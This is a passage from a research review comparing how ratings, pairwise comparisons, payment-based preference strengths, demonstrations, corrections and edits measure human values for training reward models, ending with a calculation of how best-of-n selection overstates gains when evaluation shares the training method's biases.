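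To separate the effect of the response scale from the effect of seeing both answers, Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7 with both answers visible, and converted them into winners and ties. These results disagreed with the ratings of single answers in 58% of 500 cases, almost as often as comparisons did, although the scale was the same. This fits the research on evaluability, in which seeing two options together changed how much each attribute counted. But nobody repeated the single-answer ratings, so it is unclear how often two rounds of them would have disagreed.

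### Answers selected by one method and judged by the other

The better argument comes from an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues used the two kinds of feedback to select answers. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. Some people compared the selected answers directly with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, while others rated each answer separately.

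A randomly drawn Alpaca answer beat DaVinci-003 33.9% of the time in direct comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. The next table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate.

| How people judged the answers | Gain with the comparison-trained model | Gain with the rating-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Rating | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The comparison-trained model was clearly ahead when people compared answers, and slightly behind when they rated them. Random error in the training data can't easily explain this. Such error would make a reward model worse at picking good answers, but it wouldn't make its picks look better under one way of judging than another. The comparison-trained model seems to have learned something that people valued more when they saw two answers side by side.

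The statistical support is weaker than the table suggests. Bansal and colleagues' chart has 95% error bars but doesn't give their size. With 553 instructions, the margin of error is up to about 4 points for a single win rate and about 6 points for the difference between two. The comparison-trained model's 5.9-point lead under comparison is therefore close to the margin of error, and its 0.7-point deficit under rating is well within it. That model may also have been better, with ratings too coarse to show it because they tie so often.

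Two follow-up experiments make that explanation less likely, at least for AI judges. The first used a different kind of reward model, with GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT, as the judge. Each model did better under the method used to train it. The comparison-trained model won 47.3% to 43.9% under comparison, and the rating-trained model won 47.7% to 42.0% under rating. In the second, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so that both reward models used the same training formula. The comparison-trained model still led under comparison (47.3% to 45%) and trailed under rating (42.0% to 46%). The difference seems to come from the feedback rather than from how the models learned from it.

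However, GPT-3.5 supplied all the training feedback in these experiments because there was too little human data. When GPT-3.5 is also the judge, the results show only that its ratings and comparisons differ systematically. The human evaluation is more informative because it suggests that people's comparisons share something with GPT-3.5's comparisons that people's ratings lack. Comparisons may detect real quality better than ratings do, or they may be more easily swayed by the surface features known to mislead AI judges. A much better test would train one reward model on human ratings and another on human comparisons of the same answers, then have new people judge both models using ratings and comparisons.

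### The same people using both methods

Bansal and colleagues used different people for each method, so some of the disagreement they found could come from differences between people. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, the same annotators gave both judgements, but they did so in one task and so had reason to be consistent. The instructions for comparing answers also contained rules that cannot apply to a single answer. Annotators were supposed to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers, and to choose "slightly better" only if the answers were equally correct and followed instructions equally well.

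These rules matter when two answers have equal helpfulness ratings. Annotators still preferred one answer in almost half of those pairs, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that comparisons are more fine-grained. That may be right, but some of the extra detail may come from the tie-breaking rule. An annotator who likes long and short answers equally would follow the rule and choose the shorter one, so the comparison data would show a preference for short answers that the ratings would not.

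A training experiment confirms that the comparisons contain information the ratings lack, but does not show what that information is. When a reward model trained on ratings was trained further on the comparisons, its RewardBench score rose by 0.7 points. Further training on the same ratings, converted into comparisons, left the score almost unchanged. The gain is small, and RewardBench may favour a model that has learned how people compare, because the benchmark is itself made of comparisons.

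Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came closer to a clean test by putting the two tasks in separate sessions. They recruited 33 computer science students and used 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one session, each student scored single answers from 1 to 5. In another, with the items reshuffled, the student saw the same answers in pairs and picked the better one or chose "none". The researchers left "quality" undefined so that students would apply their own standards. Two students judged each pair, so the effect of changing the method can be compared with the effect of changing the person.

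| What changed | Same result | Opposite winners | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (same student) | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Student (both rating) | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Student (both comparing) | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |

In the remaining cases, only one of the two judgements was a tie. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. A student's own judgements agreed across methods slightly more than different students' judgements agreed within a method. When both of a student's judgements picked a winner, they picked opposite winners in 17% to 23% of pairs. This is well below the 34% in Bansal and colleagues' data and below the 32% expected from noise at the retest rate.

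Dsouza and Kovatchev nevertheless conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure "different underlying phenomena". They argue that agreement is weaker across methods than within them, but this holds only after they remove the pairs on which two students differed most. Kappa between students then rises to 0.61 for ratings and 0.64 for comparisons, compared with 0.56 across methods. Removing those pairs is bound to raise agreement between students, so the unfiltered figures are a fairer guide.

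They also point out that items that were difficult with one method were rarely difficult with the other. The amount of disagreement between two students on an item in one task correlated at only 0.2 with the amount of disagreement on that item in the other. But with just two students per item, a single careless answer can make an easy item look ambiguous, so the correlation would probably be low even if both tasks were difficult for the same reasons.

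Dsouza and Kovatchev's data contain some evidence of a method effect. By a rough calculation, agreement between two students averaged about 0.31 when one rated and the other compared, and 0.39 when both used the same method. Each pair had four labels, because two students each used both methods. Overall agreement among the four labels was 0.40 on a similar index, which is roughly an average over the six ways of matching two of them. The table gives four of these matches: one between the two students' ratings, one between their comparisons, and two between a student's own rating and comparison. For the overall average to be 0.40, the other two matches, between one student's rating and the other's comparison, have to average about 0.31.

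If ratings and comparisons captured the same shared opinion of the answers, two students would agree equally well whether they used the same method or different ones. The fall from 0.39 to 0.31 implies a corrected correlation of around 0.8 between the shared opinions that the two methods capture. Because the numbers are rounded and the dataset is small, the true value could plausibly be 0.7 or 0.9, and 1 is hard to rule out. The estimate also doesn't cover whatever is particular to one student, which could have been measured only if the students had repeated each task.

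### Asking how much better an answer is

Even if ratings and comparisons ranked every pair of answers the same way, training on them could produce different chatbots, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one answer is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method based only on which answer won can always find the model a developer would prefer.

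Their proof needs just two prompts. Suppose Model A gives the better answer to a medical question and Model B writes the better birthday poem. One developer cares more about the medical answer and another cares more about the poem, but both prefer A's answer and B's poem. Since their comparisons are the same, a method that relies on comparisons has to choose the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them even if they make more comparisons of the same kind.

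The Bradley-Terry formula infers the size of a reward gap from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum object that this measures how easy a difference is to see. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the choice rates are about the same, the formula infers similar gaps, although the medical error matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is not enough to calculate a choice rate for that pair.

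Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to get the better of two answers. A reward model then learns to score the answers so that the gap between their scores matches the stated amount. Five paid labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that each judgement took 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Because some labellers name larger sums in general, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation.

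In the most direct test, labellers compared two models' differing answers to three prompts. They picked the better answer to each prompt and stated an amount, then chose between the two models as a whole. Across 401 cases, a method that used the amounts identified the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a method that used only the comparisons. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the method using the amounts was right in 32 of these, the method using only the comparisons was right in 4, and the labeller had no preference in the other 12.

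This is good evidence that strength of preference matters, but weaker evidence that stated payments measure it well. The same labellers supplied the amounts and the final choice, so a labeller could have made the choice by adding up the amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the test and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. No money changed hands, although they cite a meta-analysis suggesting that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs given to more than one of them, so payments don't avoid the noise in ordinary comparisons.

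The dataset also can't show whether labellers reverse their preferences as the gamblers did. Labellers put their preferred answer on top and then entered an amount for moving up to it, so the payment always favours the chosen answer. In a better test, people would price each answer separately and compare the answers on another day. The finding that people overprice bets with large prizes would not carry over directly, because chatbot answers don't contain sums of money that people could base their prices on. But people might well pay more for long answers because they seem to have taken more work to write.

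Whitfill and Slocum also trained chatbots on the two kinds of data. Those trained with a comparison-based method favoured the preferred answer more often than those trained with the payment-based method when the answers differed in style (66.7% against 55.6%), but slightly less often when they differed in substance (44.8% against 47.2%). Another AI model sorted the answers into these groups, and the figures have no error bars. If the pattern holds up, two types of feedback can rank answers in the same order, yet training on them can give chatbots different priorities.

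### Reading an answer and hearing it

How people take in an answer is also part of the method, and Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) changed only that in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot answers mentioned earlier, each with two possible answers. One group read the answers and another heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Both groups scored each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 and then picked a winner or declared a tie. The analysis covered 94 people, with about nine ratings per answer in each group.

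Average scores were fairly reliable in both groups, at 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. But when Broukhim and colleagues compared the average scores of the two answers to each prompt, the groups preferred the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts. This looks like a clear example of method variance, because scores were reliable within each method but agreement between the methods was close to chance.

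The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the reliability figures describe differences among all 200 answers. If everyone gives high scores to both answers to an easy question and low scores to both answers to a hard one, reliability will be high even if nobody can tell which answer to the same question is better. Choosing a winner depends entirely on the smaller difference between two answers to the same question. In a resampling analysis, when an AI model had scored the two answers about equally, a single person's ratings matched the winner chosen by their own group only 49% to 52% of the time. Many winners would therefore probably have changed with a new group of readers, even without a switch from reading to listening.

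A statistical model of the individual ratings gives better evidence for an effect of format. Broukhim and colleagues calculated how much each person preferred one answer over the other, and found that the difference between readers and listeners varied from prompt to prompt by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The difference had a standard deviation of about 13 points on the 100-point scale but averaged nearly zero across prompts, so adding a fixed correction to the audio scores would not bring them into line with the text scores.

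The type of prompt may account for some of this variation. Forty of the 100 prompts made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation. Readers and listeners preferred different answers for 68% of these, compared with 35% of the prompts that stood alone. Random error alone would produce at most 50% disagreement on average, so a rate of 68% suggests that the two groups wanted different things. But with only forty prompts, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time, and Broukhim and colleagues offer prompt type as one of several possible explanations.

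Longer answers earned higher scores in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, perhaps because listeners can't see at a glance how long an answer is. In their written reasons, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, and readers used "detail" and "response" more often. When readers declared a winner, their two scores differed by 42 points on average, compared with 28 for listeners. This looks like a failure of measurement invariance, since the same gap in scores goes with a firmer preference among listeners than among readers. A developer who counted any gap below 30 points as a tie would discard many more of the listeners' real preferences than of the readers'.

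In a follow-up on 30 prompts, a more expressive synthetic voice reduced the difference in these gaps between readers and listeners by about 61%, though this estimate was uncertain. Listeners heard answers that language models had written to be read, so the study doesn't show how people judge answers written for speech. However, many developers do convert text datasets into audio and assume that the original preferences still apply.

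### What people say they want and what they reward

People can also state their values directly, for example on a chatbot's settings page. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether these statements match people's ratings, again using PRISM. Before talking to any chatbot, 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. If the two measures agree, someone who puts factuality first should reward factual answers more than other people do.

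Chen and colleagues first used software to measure each quality by a feature of the text. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for safety they counted cautious phrases. People who said a quality mattered more to them rewarded its text feature with only 0.09 extra rating points on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.30).

Participants also rated how well their chosen answers did on each quality, and most of the text features were only weakly related to those ratings. People did not rate answers full of numbers and names as especially factual, or answers with cautious phrases as safer. The failure could therefore lie in the researchers' measure of factuality rather than in participants' knowledge of what they want.

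To get closer to what people perceive, Chen and colleagues built a profile of each language model from other participants' ratings of its answers. Stated priorities now had a clear effect, as people who said a quality mattered more gave relatively higher scores to models that others considered strong on it. The average effect was 0.93 points, or 0.85 after controlling for the text features.

A model with a good reputation for one quality usually has a good reputation for all of them, so this result might only reflect how good each model is overall. Chen and colleagues tested this by mismatching the qualities, for instance by pairing people's priority for one quality with the models' reputation for another. The average effect fell to −0.06. The agreement between priorities and ratings is small on a 100-point scale, but it appears only when the qualities match. Few studies of chatbot feedback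 include such a test of discriminant validity.

Length had the strongest influence on ratings, although the survey never mentioned it. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length raised the score by 5.6 points. Lists and headings added 1.9, and language that refused the request or stressed that the writer was an AI took away 2.1. The effect of length could be a bias that ratings add to people's values, or people may have used length as a clue to qualities they said they wanted, since they also perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints.

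After each conversation, participants could write feedback in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their later ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. At least part of the effect of length therefore reflects differences in what people want. Participants' priorities among the seven listed qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length. The software that searched for requests about length found only about a fifth of them, so the study probably understates how much can be learned from people's comments.

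Stable differences between people are still hard to use for predicting their preferences. Most participants had about six conversations, too few to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which answers people would prefer in a new conversation, the best use of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while replacing the shared model with a better one that used no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

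## Demonstrations and corrections compared with stated judgements

When people rate or compare chatbot answers, they judge existing work. To give a demonstration or a correction, they have to produce something, so the result depends on their skill and effort as well as their values. For example, someone may settle for a first draft because a better one would take another half hour. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite the argument that demonstrations can be slow and difficult to give. In their own study, they asked people only for ratings, which participants said took little mental effort.

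A demonstration can also misrepresent what a person wants because the interface is hard to use, as with a heavy robot arm or a game that runs too fast. People who know that a machine is learning from them may exaggerate to make a point. Corrections start from someone else's work, so they may not show everything the person would change. A user who deletes one false sentence and leaves the rest alone may dislike the rest too, but not enough to rewrite it.

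Ordinary feedback mixes a person's values with random error or method variance. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling people what to value.

### Demonstrating and comparing under a known reward

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used this idea to measure how accurately people give different types of feedback. They showed each person a reward, such as a list of points for stepping on tiles of different colours, and asked for demonstrations and comparisons that followed it. The person's own tastes didn't matter, so any departure from the best response was an error in giving the feedback.

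They summarise these errors with the rationality coefficient, β, which they fit separately for each feedback type. The fitted β is the one that makes the person's choices most probable under the softmax formula. In other words, it maximises the sum, over all the person's choices, of

β·r(choice) − log(sum over options c of e^(β·r(c)))

Suppose the known reward gives three paths the values 2, 1 and 0. When a person compares the best two, they pick the better one 95% of the time, which gives β = 2.9. When they steer along a path themselves, they end up on the best one 50% of the time, the middle one 31% and the worst one 19%, which gives β = 0.48. The reward is the same in both cases, so the difference in β comes from the feedback method. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work often sets β to 1 for all types of feedback. Doing so here would make a robot give the demonstrations too much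 weight and the comparisons too little.

In the human study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose. The game moved six steps a second, and if the player pressed no key, the marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, people could take as long as they liked, and the screen showed both routes and how many steps each one spent on every colour.

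The researchers then tried to infer each reward from a person's feedback, using a β fitted to that person's feedback on the other four rewards. The fitted β gave better results than a β of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people had answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which of the two types to ask for (p = 0.0001). The study had only seven people and five trials from each, so these p-values may overstate the evidence.

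The study's design can't show that demonstrations are noisier than comparisons in general, partly because people gave all their demonstrations first and so had more practice by the time they made comparisons. The more useful contribution is the method, which measures the error in each feedback type directly. An important limit is that participants had a list of points in front of them, so they didn't have to form a preference while answering, as some of the gamblers in the pricing experiments may have done. The gap between demonstrations and comparisons could be larger with people's real values.

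### The cost of assuming too much accuracy

In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Two of their proofs help explain why. If a person always picks the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the robot assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

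In an invented example of the effect one mistake can have, a person values A by 1 more than B and chooses A in nine comparisons out of ten. The learner initially assigns equal probability to this reward and to one that values A and B equally.

| Assumed β | Odds after ten comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (far too low) | 1.5 to 1 for the true reward |
| 2.2 (fits the choices) | 40 to 1 for the true reward |
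| 10 (far too high) | 22 to 1 against the true reward |

With β = 10, the learner infers that the person is probably indifferent, even though they chose correctly nine times out of ten, because someone as accurate as β = 10 assumes would almost never have made the tenth choice. With β = 0.1, it learns very little but still gives the correct preference slightly more weight.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a low β, but their results suggest two exceptions. When β was too low, the robot behaved almost as well, but its estimates of the reward values became less accurate. So the advice suits a developer who wants good behaviour better than a researcher who wants to measure values. A low β can also make a program request the wrong type of feedback. In one simulation, comparisons were very accurate (β = 10) and demonstrations nearly random (β = 0.1), and a program that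 used β = 1 for both chose poorly between them.

Even when demonstrations and comparisons have the same β, its level determines which is more informative. When β is high, people choose accurately, and demonstrations reveal more because people choose from every path they could take. When β is low, comparisons reveal more, because people giving demonstrations often wander through places that have little bearing on the reward, while a comparison can offer them two options that differ in a relevant way.

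### Biases that fitting β does not repair

People also err in consistent ways. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, or who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. When a simulated person was both short-sighted and drawn to intense moments, the loss was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a full model of the biases. A loss of 0 means the robot behaved as well as if it knew the true reward, and a loss of 1 means it did no better than chance.

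Optimism caused problems partly because the best-fitting β differed between rewards, so a value from the calibration task did not carry over to the next task. When optimism was extreme, no candidate reward fitted the behaviour well. Extreme short-sightedness caused the opposite problem, as nearly every candidate fitted about equally well.

A bias can also distort one type of feedback but not another. Ghosal and colleagues point out that false beliefs about where actions lead will affect a demonstration but not a comparison of two finished routes, because the person uses those beliefs to plan the demonstration. A driver who underestimates the danger of a junction might demonstrate a shortcut through it. If shown recordings of a slow trip and a crash at that junction, the same driver would choose the slow trip, so the two responses conflict even though the driver's values haven't changed.

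### Demonstrations meant to teach

People may also deliberately depart from the best behaviour. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal demonstrator, who simply pursues the reward, from a pedagogic one, who tries to show a learner what the reward is. In its example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed but doesn't know whether walking on grass is. If grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator takes each route equally often, while a pedagogic one always crosses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

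Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that grass is allowed or forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden rises to two-thirds if the robot assumes a literal person, and to certainty if it assumes a teacher. If the person is in fact literal and grass is allowed, the robot that assumed a teacher is certain of something false, while the other has only raised its probability of the wrong answer to two-thirds.

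Milli and Dragan prove more generally that a robot never does worse by taking a teacher literally than by mistaking a literal person for a teacher. In their proof, the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, and a teacher is defined as doing at least as well with that robot as a literal person does.

They tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online participants moved around a grid. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted two points, so there were eight possible rewards. One group earned a bonus only for their own points. The other group's bonus also counted the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration and then play a separate grid. Wanting to teach changed how people demonstrated the same kind of reward. The second group more often visited several safe colours and walked in loops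 over safe tiles.

With only eight rewards to consider, a robot can't misread those loops too badly. A robot that considered a wider range of rewards might infer that the person likes walking in circles, and the person's comparisons would then contradict their demonstrations.

The theory implies that a robot should expect teaching from people who are trying to teach. In the data, though, the literal robot inferred these people's rewards slightly better, though not significantly so. One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, and the literal model better described 89.7% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of teachers, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the shortfall, and they attribute the rest to unknown differences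 between people and the model.

A more accurate model of people would not necessarily fix this, because a model can fit someone's demonstrations well and still lead to the wrong values. Milli and Dragan construct a small dataset in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet gives the true rewards a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). The first model predicts better only where the behaviour is unambiguous and either model would infer the right reward. It predicts worse where the behaviour is ambiguous and the choice of model affects which reward is inferred.

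### Six simulated types from one reward

Researchers can also simulate human feedback with a computer, which lets them collect far more of it. Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback in ten environments. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for a group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons of two such groups. In six of the environments, simulated bodies learn to walk, run or swim. Three others have cars in traffic, and one has a robot arm. The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback and then trained new agents on each reward model.

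In the six movement tasks, most feedback types led to rewards that correlated highly with the true one, but demonstrations and corrections did not. Humanoid agents still came close to expert performance despite low correlations, particularly with demonstrations, and in the swimming task demonstrations beat every other type. Four-legged agents, however, performed well below expert level even with rewards that correlated highly with the true one. A low correlation need not mean different behaviour, as the hall and kitchen rewards also showed.

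Much of the divergence between ratings and demonstrations or corrections seems to follow from how Metz and colleagues generated the feedback, rather than from demonstrations and corrections measuring something that ratings don't. For ratings, they added up the true reward over a clip of behaviour and sorted the totals into ten bins. For comparisons, they checked which of two clips had the higher total. Both types come almost directly from the true reward, so high correlations are expected.

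Demonstrations and corrections came from trained agents. The researchers restarted the simulation where a clip had begun, let several expert agents take over and chose the best run. If that run beat the original clip, they used it alone as a demonstration and paired it with the original as a correction. A reward model trained on such data can succeed by recognising anything typical of experts, such as a particular way of running, without learning how much each movement is worth.

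The experts were also imperfect. In one walking task, the four scored between 3,717 and 5,860, although all had trained on the same reward. Metz and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their approach to be that ratings reflect the reward itself, while demonstrations reflect what agents managed to learn from it. The corrections were also unrealistic because each was a completely new run from the same starting point and kept nothing of the behaviour it replaced, whereas a person who edits a paragraph usually keeps most of it.

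As in the maze task of Gleave and colleagues, different types of feedback led to very different rewards even though the values behind them were identical. Only data from people can show how far their demonstrations diverge from their ratings.

Metz and colleagues also averaged the six reward models. In one running task, the average did as well as the best single feedback type. In the walking task, it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the more certain models did not reliably help. In a smaller pilot on the running task, every pair of types that left out corrections did better than either type alone, and combinations that included corrections did worse.

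Averaging works best when each model makes different errors. These six models had fewer than six independent sources, because ratings and comparisons came from the same totals, and demonstrations and corrections came from the same expert runs. If the expert runs have a quirk, two of the six models will share it and the average will keep some of it.

### Correcting a robot arm

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) collected three types of feedback. Participants guided a robot arm through a whole task, pushed it during a movement to fix one part, and compared movements they had watched. The robot learned a single reward from all three types. For each demonstration, it generated slightly distorted copies and learned to score the person's version higher. For each correction, it learned to score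 the corrected stretch above both the original movement and distorted copies of the correction.

This assumes that the person's correction was better than any similar one, not just better than the robot's original motion. Suppose someone wants a robot arm to carry a cup just above the table, but pushes it only halfway down and gives up because the arm is heavy. The robot would be right to infer that the person prefers halfway down to the original height, but wrong to infer that they prefer it to slightly lower.

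In simulations with six pieces of feedback, two of each of the three types worked better than six of one type or three each of two types. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, which Mehta and Losey attribute to timing. The simulated person gave all the demonstrations at once, but the robot updated its behaviour between corrections, so each new correction could address whatever was still wrong. A developer comparing the two results could easily mistake this effect of timing for an effect of feedback type.

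In the human study, 15 people each taught one of three tasks to a robot that used four learning methods in turn. On two tasks, the combined method came closer to the ideal movement than two of the three other methods, and on the third task it came closer than all three. The other methods learned from different mixes of feedback, so the improvement may come from using three types of feedback, from a better algorithm, or both. In a survey, people rated the combined method as the better learner, but did not find it significantly easier to teach.

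Participants using two of the rival methods could correct part of a movement, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from doing the task that they kept demonstrating the whole of it. If people correct a system only when it is nearly right, and otherwise demonstrate the whole task again, corrections and demonstrations will cover different behaviour even if the methods do not otherwise differ.

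The study did not test whether the three types of feedback agree. The robot pooled them, and two pieces of each type per person would have been too little data to learn a separate reward from each type. Each person also made corrections in response to what the robot had learned from their demonstrations, so the two measurements were not independent.

### Editing a chatbot's draft

A learner can treat a user's edit to a text as a preference for the new text over the old, as an example to imitate, or as a score that gets worse as the user changes more. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several algorithms for learning from edits and shows that none is always best. A simple combination worked best in two domains, but the paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

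*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives a constructed example of how a draft can anchor an edit. A language model plays a user who wants an encyclopedia article on hot dogs summarised for young children. The writing assistant has wrongly inferred that this user likes a question-and-answer format, so it drafts the summary that way. The simulated user edits the draft to suit children but keeps the questions and answers. When the same simulated user writes a summary from scratch, it doesn't use that format. Learning from the edit would therefore reinforce the assistant's wrong inference.

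Counting changes can also mislead. The same paper compares two haiku about hot dogs, which both fit a user's preference, with a plain sentence that doesn't. On a scale where 0 means identical, the edit distance between the two haiku is 0.85, but their distances from the plain sentence are 0.76 and 0.81. So a user who replaced one good haiku with the other would look less satisfied than a user who replaced the plain sentence with a haiku.

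These examples show that anchoring and misleading edit counts are possible, but not how common they are among people. Researchers could test this by giving some participants drafts with an irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and asking others to write from scratch. If bullet points remain in the edited texts much more often than they appear in the texts written from scratch, the difference is due to the draft.

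### Written examples and comparisons by the same people

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tested whether a person comparing outputs prefers those of a model trained on a few of that person's own texts. Their method, DITTO, assumes that the person's texts are better than anything the model writes, and that the model's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. It uses these assumptions to generate many comparisons from a handful of demonstrations, without the person making any of the comparisons.

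Sixteen people, many of them doctoral students, each supplied two emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a draft by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and often changed nearly half of it. The emails were therefore partly corrections, and may have kept some traits of GPT-4's writing. The same people then compared emails from five systems for two new tasks, without knowing which system wrote each email.

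| System | What it knew about the person | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Their four emails, turned into comparisons | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Their four emails, as text to imitate | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 | Their four emails, included in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 | Instructions they wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 | Nothing | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead is good evidence of convergent validity, since what it learned from people's writing carried over to their judgements on new tasks. The lead doesn't establish discriminant validity, because none of the five systems had learned from a different participant's emails. DITTO may have picked up a taste that nearly everyone shares. GPT-4's emails were full of clichés such as "hope this message finds you well", and training on almost anyone's emails might have removed those. If a model trained on a stranger's emails had won 65% of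 the comparisons, there would be little reason to think the demonstrations had captured individual values.

Examples also scored higher than instructions in the table, at 51.6% against 46.9%, but the difference could easily be chance. Each system took part in only 128 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points.

Only one person, an author of the paper, supplied both demonstrations and a large set of comparisons as training data. Training on four demonstrations with DITTO worked better than training on 500 comparisons of the original model's outputs. Even when the model had first been trained on the demonstrations, which brought its outputs closer to what the author wanted, 500 comparisons did not match DITTO. Shaikh and colleagues explain that the original model's outputs were too far from the author's own writing for choices between them to provide much information about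 what the author wanted. For example, picking the less stiff of two stiff emails reveals little about how someone would write to a friend. The gap is therefore not evidence that the author's comparisons and demonstrations expressed different values.

DITTO's central assumption is that people prefer their own text to the model's. This also remains untested, because the participants' own emails were not among the options. The assumption seems reasonable for doctoral students writing to their advisors, but it is much less safe for someone who asked a chatbot for help because they struggle to write.

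None of these studies had the same people give all four types of feedback about the same outputs. Such a study is harder to design than one on ratings and comparisons because a demonstration is a new output, not a response to an existing one. Researchers could get around this by waiting some weeks, then asking the same people to rate and compare an unlabelled mix of their own demonstrations and corrections and a chatbot's answers. People who consistently prefer the chatbot's answers to their own probably lacked the skill or the time to write what they wanted. A preference for their own answers is harder to interpret, since they may have recognised them.

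## What training and deployment do with errors specific to one method

A difference between feedback types matters to users only if it changes what the trained system does. Some errors in a reward model hardly affect a chatbot, while others of the same size make its answers steadily worse. The effect depends mostly on whether the chatbot can raise its score by producing more of whatever the feedback method wrongly rewards.

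### Picking the best of 64 answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 64 answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. This is called best-of-n sampling, and it is the simplest way to use a reward model. Leaving out random error, each answer's score has two parts:

learned reward = value + method part

In this invented case, the value and the method part (such as extra credit for liveliness) are independent and normally distributed across answers, with means of 0 and variances of 1 and 0.5. Their sum, the learned reward, has a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer's learned reward averages about 2.34 × 1.22 = 2.87.

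Only part of this gain is value, because an answer can also win by having a large method part. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that, under these assumptions, the gain divides in proportion to the variances. Value accounts for two-thirds of the variance, so 1.91 of the 2.87 comes from value and 0.96 from the method part. Choosing answers by a perfect measure of value would have raised value by 2.34.

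A developer who now wants to know how much the answers have improved will get a different result from each evaluation method:

| Method used to evaluate the chosen answers | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| The same method as in training | 2.87 |
| A method whose own method part correlates at 0.5 with the first | 2.39 |
| A method with an independent method part | 1.91 |

Only the last figure is correct. The second method also makes errors, but they are unrelated to why these answers won, so they average out to zero. The same-method evaluation overstates the gain by half. Bansal and colleagues found the crossed results this calculation would predict, with training on comparisons helping most when people judged by comparison.

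### How realistic the calculation is

The model of independent normal draws is crude, but it fits some experiments well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a large reward model stood in for the human and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to select answers. The gain in the large model's score rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons (R² of 97% to 99%), as long as the selection was strong enough to use them. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising a reward is much like choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback.

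This formula implies that the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. The labels in this experiment came from the true reward by definition, but labels from people also contain errors specific to the feedback method, which extra data does not remove.

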